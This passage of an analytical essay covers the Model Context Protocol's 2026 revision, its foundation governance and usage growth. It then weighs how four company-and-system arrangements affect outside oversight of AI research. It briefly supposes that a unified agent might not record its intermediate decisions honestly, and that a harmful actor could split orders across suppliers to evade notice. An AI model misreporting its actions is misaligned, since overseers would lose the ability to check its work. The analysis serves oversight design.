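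MCP specifies how an application finds out which tools a server offers, calls them and shows that it has permission. As the Agentic AI Foundation explains, the designers originally had in mind a single application connecting to a program on the same computer. Later, companies ran MCP servers for many users over the internet, and some of these servers had to keep track of earlier requests. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog describes the July 2026 version as the largest revision since launch. Each request now contains everything a server needs to answer it, so any available server can handle the next one. The July 2026 version also adds extensions, including one for long-running work, and a formal policy for retiring old features.

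Such a policy is valuable because many other parts depend on design rules. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, the July changes forced advertising-technology companies to rebuild their agent servers. In Clark and Baldwin's formula, this rebuilding is Z, the cost of changing a module visible to others. Extensions reduce that cost because each has its own maintainers and version numbers, and people can revise it without changing the core.

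Futurum Group's *MCP Dev Summit 2026* reports that the maintainers limit the protocol to connecting agents with resources and want others to solve the neighbouring problems. For example, the developers of each application decide which tools to load into the model's context. Earlier in 2026, the newsletter of TinyFish, which sells web agents, noted that there was no specification yet for audit trails or for the behaviour of gateways, the programs that relay traffic to a server.

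For research, the more important gap is that MCP doesn't settle what the messages should contain. MCP could carry the toy project's task package from one service to another, but somebody would still have to choose the score and decide what goes into the results file. In Christensen's terms, MCP specifies how to request a result but doesn't make the result verifiable. It also doesn't standardise the connection between a model and its harness, which is where Thompson thinks joint design matters. Widespread use of MCP is therefore compatible with unified agents, and may even favour them, because it lets one agent reach many more tools.

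IBM owned the interfaces of System/360, whereas MCP now belongs to a foundation. In December 2025, Anthropic donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the non-profit Linux Foundation, saying it wanted MCP to stay open-source and vendor-neutral. TinyFish names Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block as the Agentic AI Foundation's co-founders, and Amazon's cloud division, Google and Microsoft as major backers. The Agentic AI Foundation credits this neutral structure with allowing OpenAI and Anthropic to write MCP Apps together, an extension that lets tools display interactive pages inside a conversation. No single company can now change the rules to shut out its rivals. But the largest members also make the most popular applications, and they could still decide which parts of the standard to support.

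MCP usage has grown quickly. The Model Context Protocol (2025) blog reported 97 million monthly downloads of its developer kits and 10,000 active servers in December 2025. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads above 400 million by July. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), ChatGPT users' tool calls in August were 98 times their January level and had more than doubled in a month. However, the download counts include automatic downloads by software, and the ChatGPT figure reveals little about scale because the January level isn't stated. The examples are mostly everyday tasks, such as checking a calendar or reading a server's logs, so they don't show that laboratories use MCP to divide up research.

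### Four combinations and their consequences for oversight

Because firms and systems can divide differently, there are four basic combinations:

| | Separate services | Unified agent |
|---|---|---|
| **One company** | Anthropic's internal MCP servers, which connect AI to its knowledge base and Slack | Claude Code running a Claude model, both designed by Anthropic |
| **Several companies** | Amazon's Bedrock, where a customer can choose a different developer's model for each service | Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, built on Anthropic's agent |

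The top-left example, from the Agentic AI Foundation, is modest, since these servers fetch information and don't carry out stages of research. But it shows that a company that makes its own models can also run separate services behind standard interfaces.

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson observed that Drexler and his critics seem to agree that the insides of services are harder to see and control than the interfaces between them. Overseers should therefore want many interfaces and access to them. In the table, the columns affect how many interfaces there are, and the rows affect who can inspect them.

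However, interfaces that suit trade may not suit oversight. Pot hooks are easy to trade partly because the cook doesn't need to know about the forge. Similarly, a bill for tokens shows how much a customer used a model but not for what purpose. An overseer of AI research would want to see plans, data sources and requests for permission, which a buyer and seller might have no reason to exchange.

When one company runs separate services, an overseer could read what passes between them, but outsiders can do so only with the company's cooperation. Anthropic, for example, made redactions to METR's assessment. A company can also merge two services or rewrite an interface without telling anyone. Transfers within a company involve no sale that would leave a record elsewhere, so effective outside oversight would need a right to inspect internal records.

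A unified agent from one company gives overseers fewer points to inspect. They can read its instructions, its calls to outside tools and its final results, but they see the decisions in between only if the agent records them honestly. They would therefore have to rely more on testing the whole agent and limiting which tools it can use. But responsibility is clear, because the same company controls the model and the harness and can correct a fault in either.

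Separate services from several companies produce the most outside records, because the parties have to define, count and pay for what they exchange. But no supplier sees the whole project, so someone with harmful aims could buy data preparation from one company, code from another and analysis from a third, and each order might look innocent. As with partial mirroring, somebody has to know about more than their own part. The operator of a platform such as Bedrock could compare a customer's orders across services, if its privacy terms allow this and the customer doesn't spread the orders over several platforms.

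When one company builds a unified agent and another sells it, the records may be divided between them. Microsoft runs Copilot Cowork under its customers' access policies, so it is well placed to log which documents the agent opens. Anthropic knows more about how it trained the model and where the model tends to fail. Investigators of an accident would need both kinds of information, and each company could blame the other's part of the system. Their contract could specify which logs each must keep and who has the authority to stop the agent.
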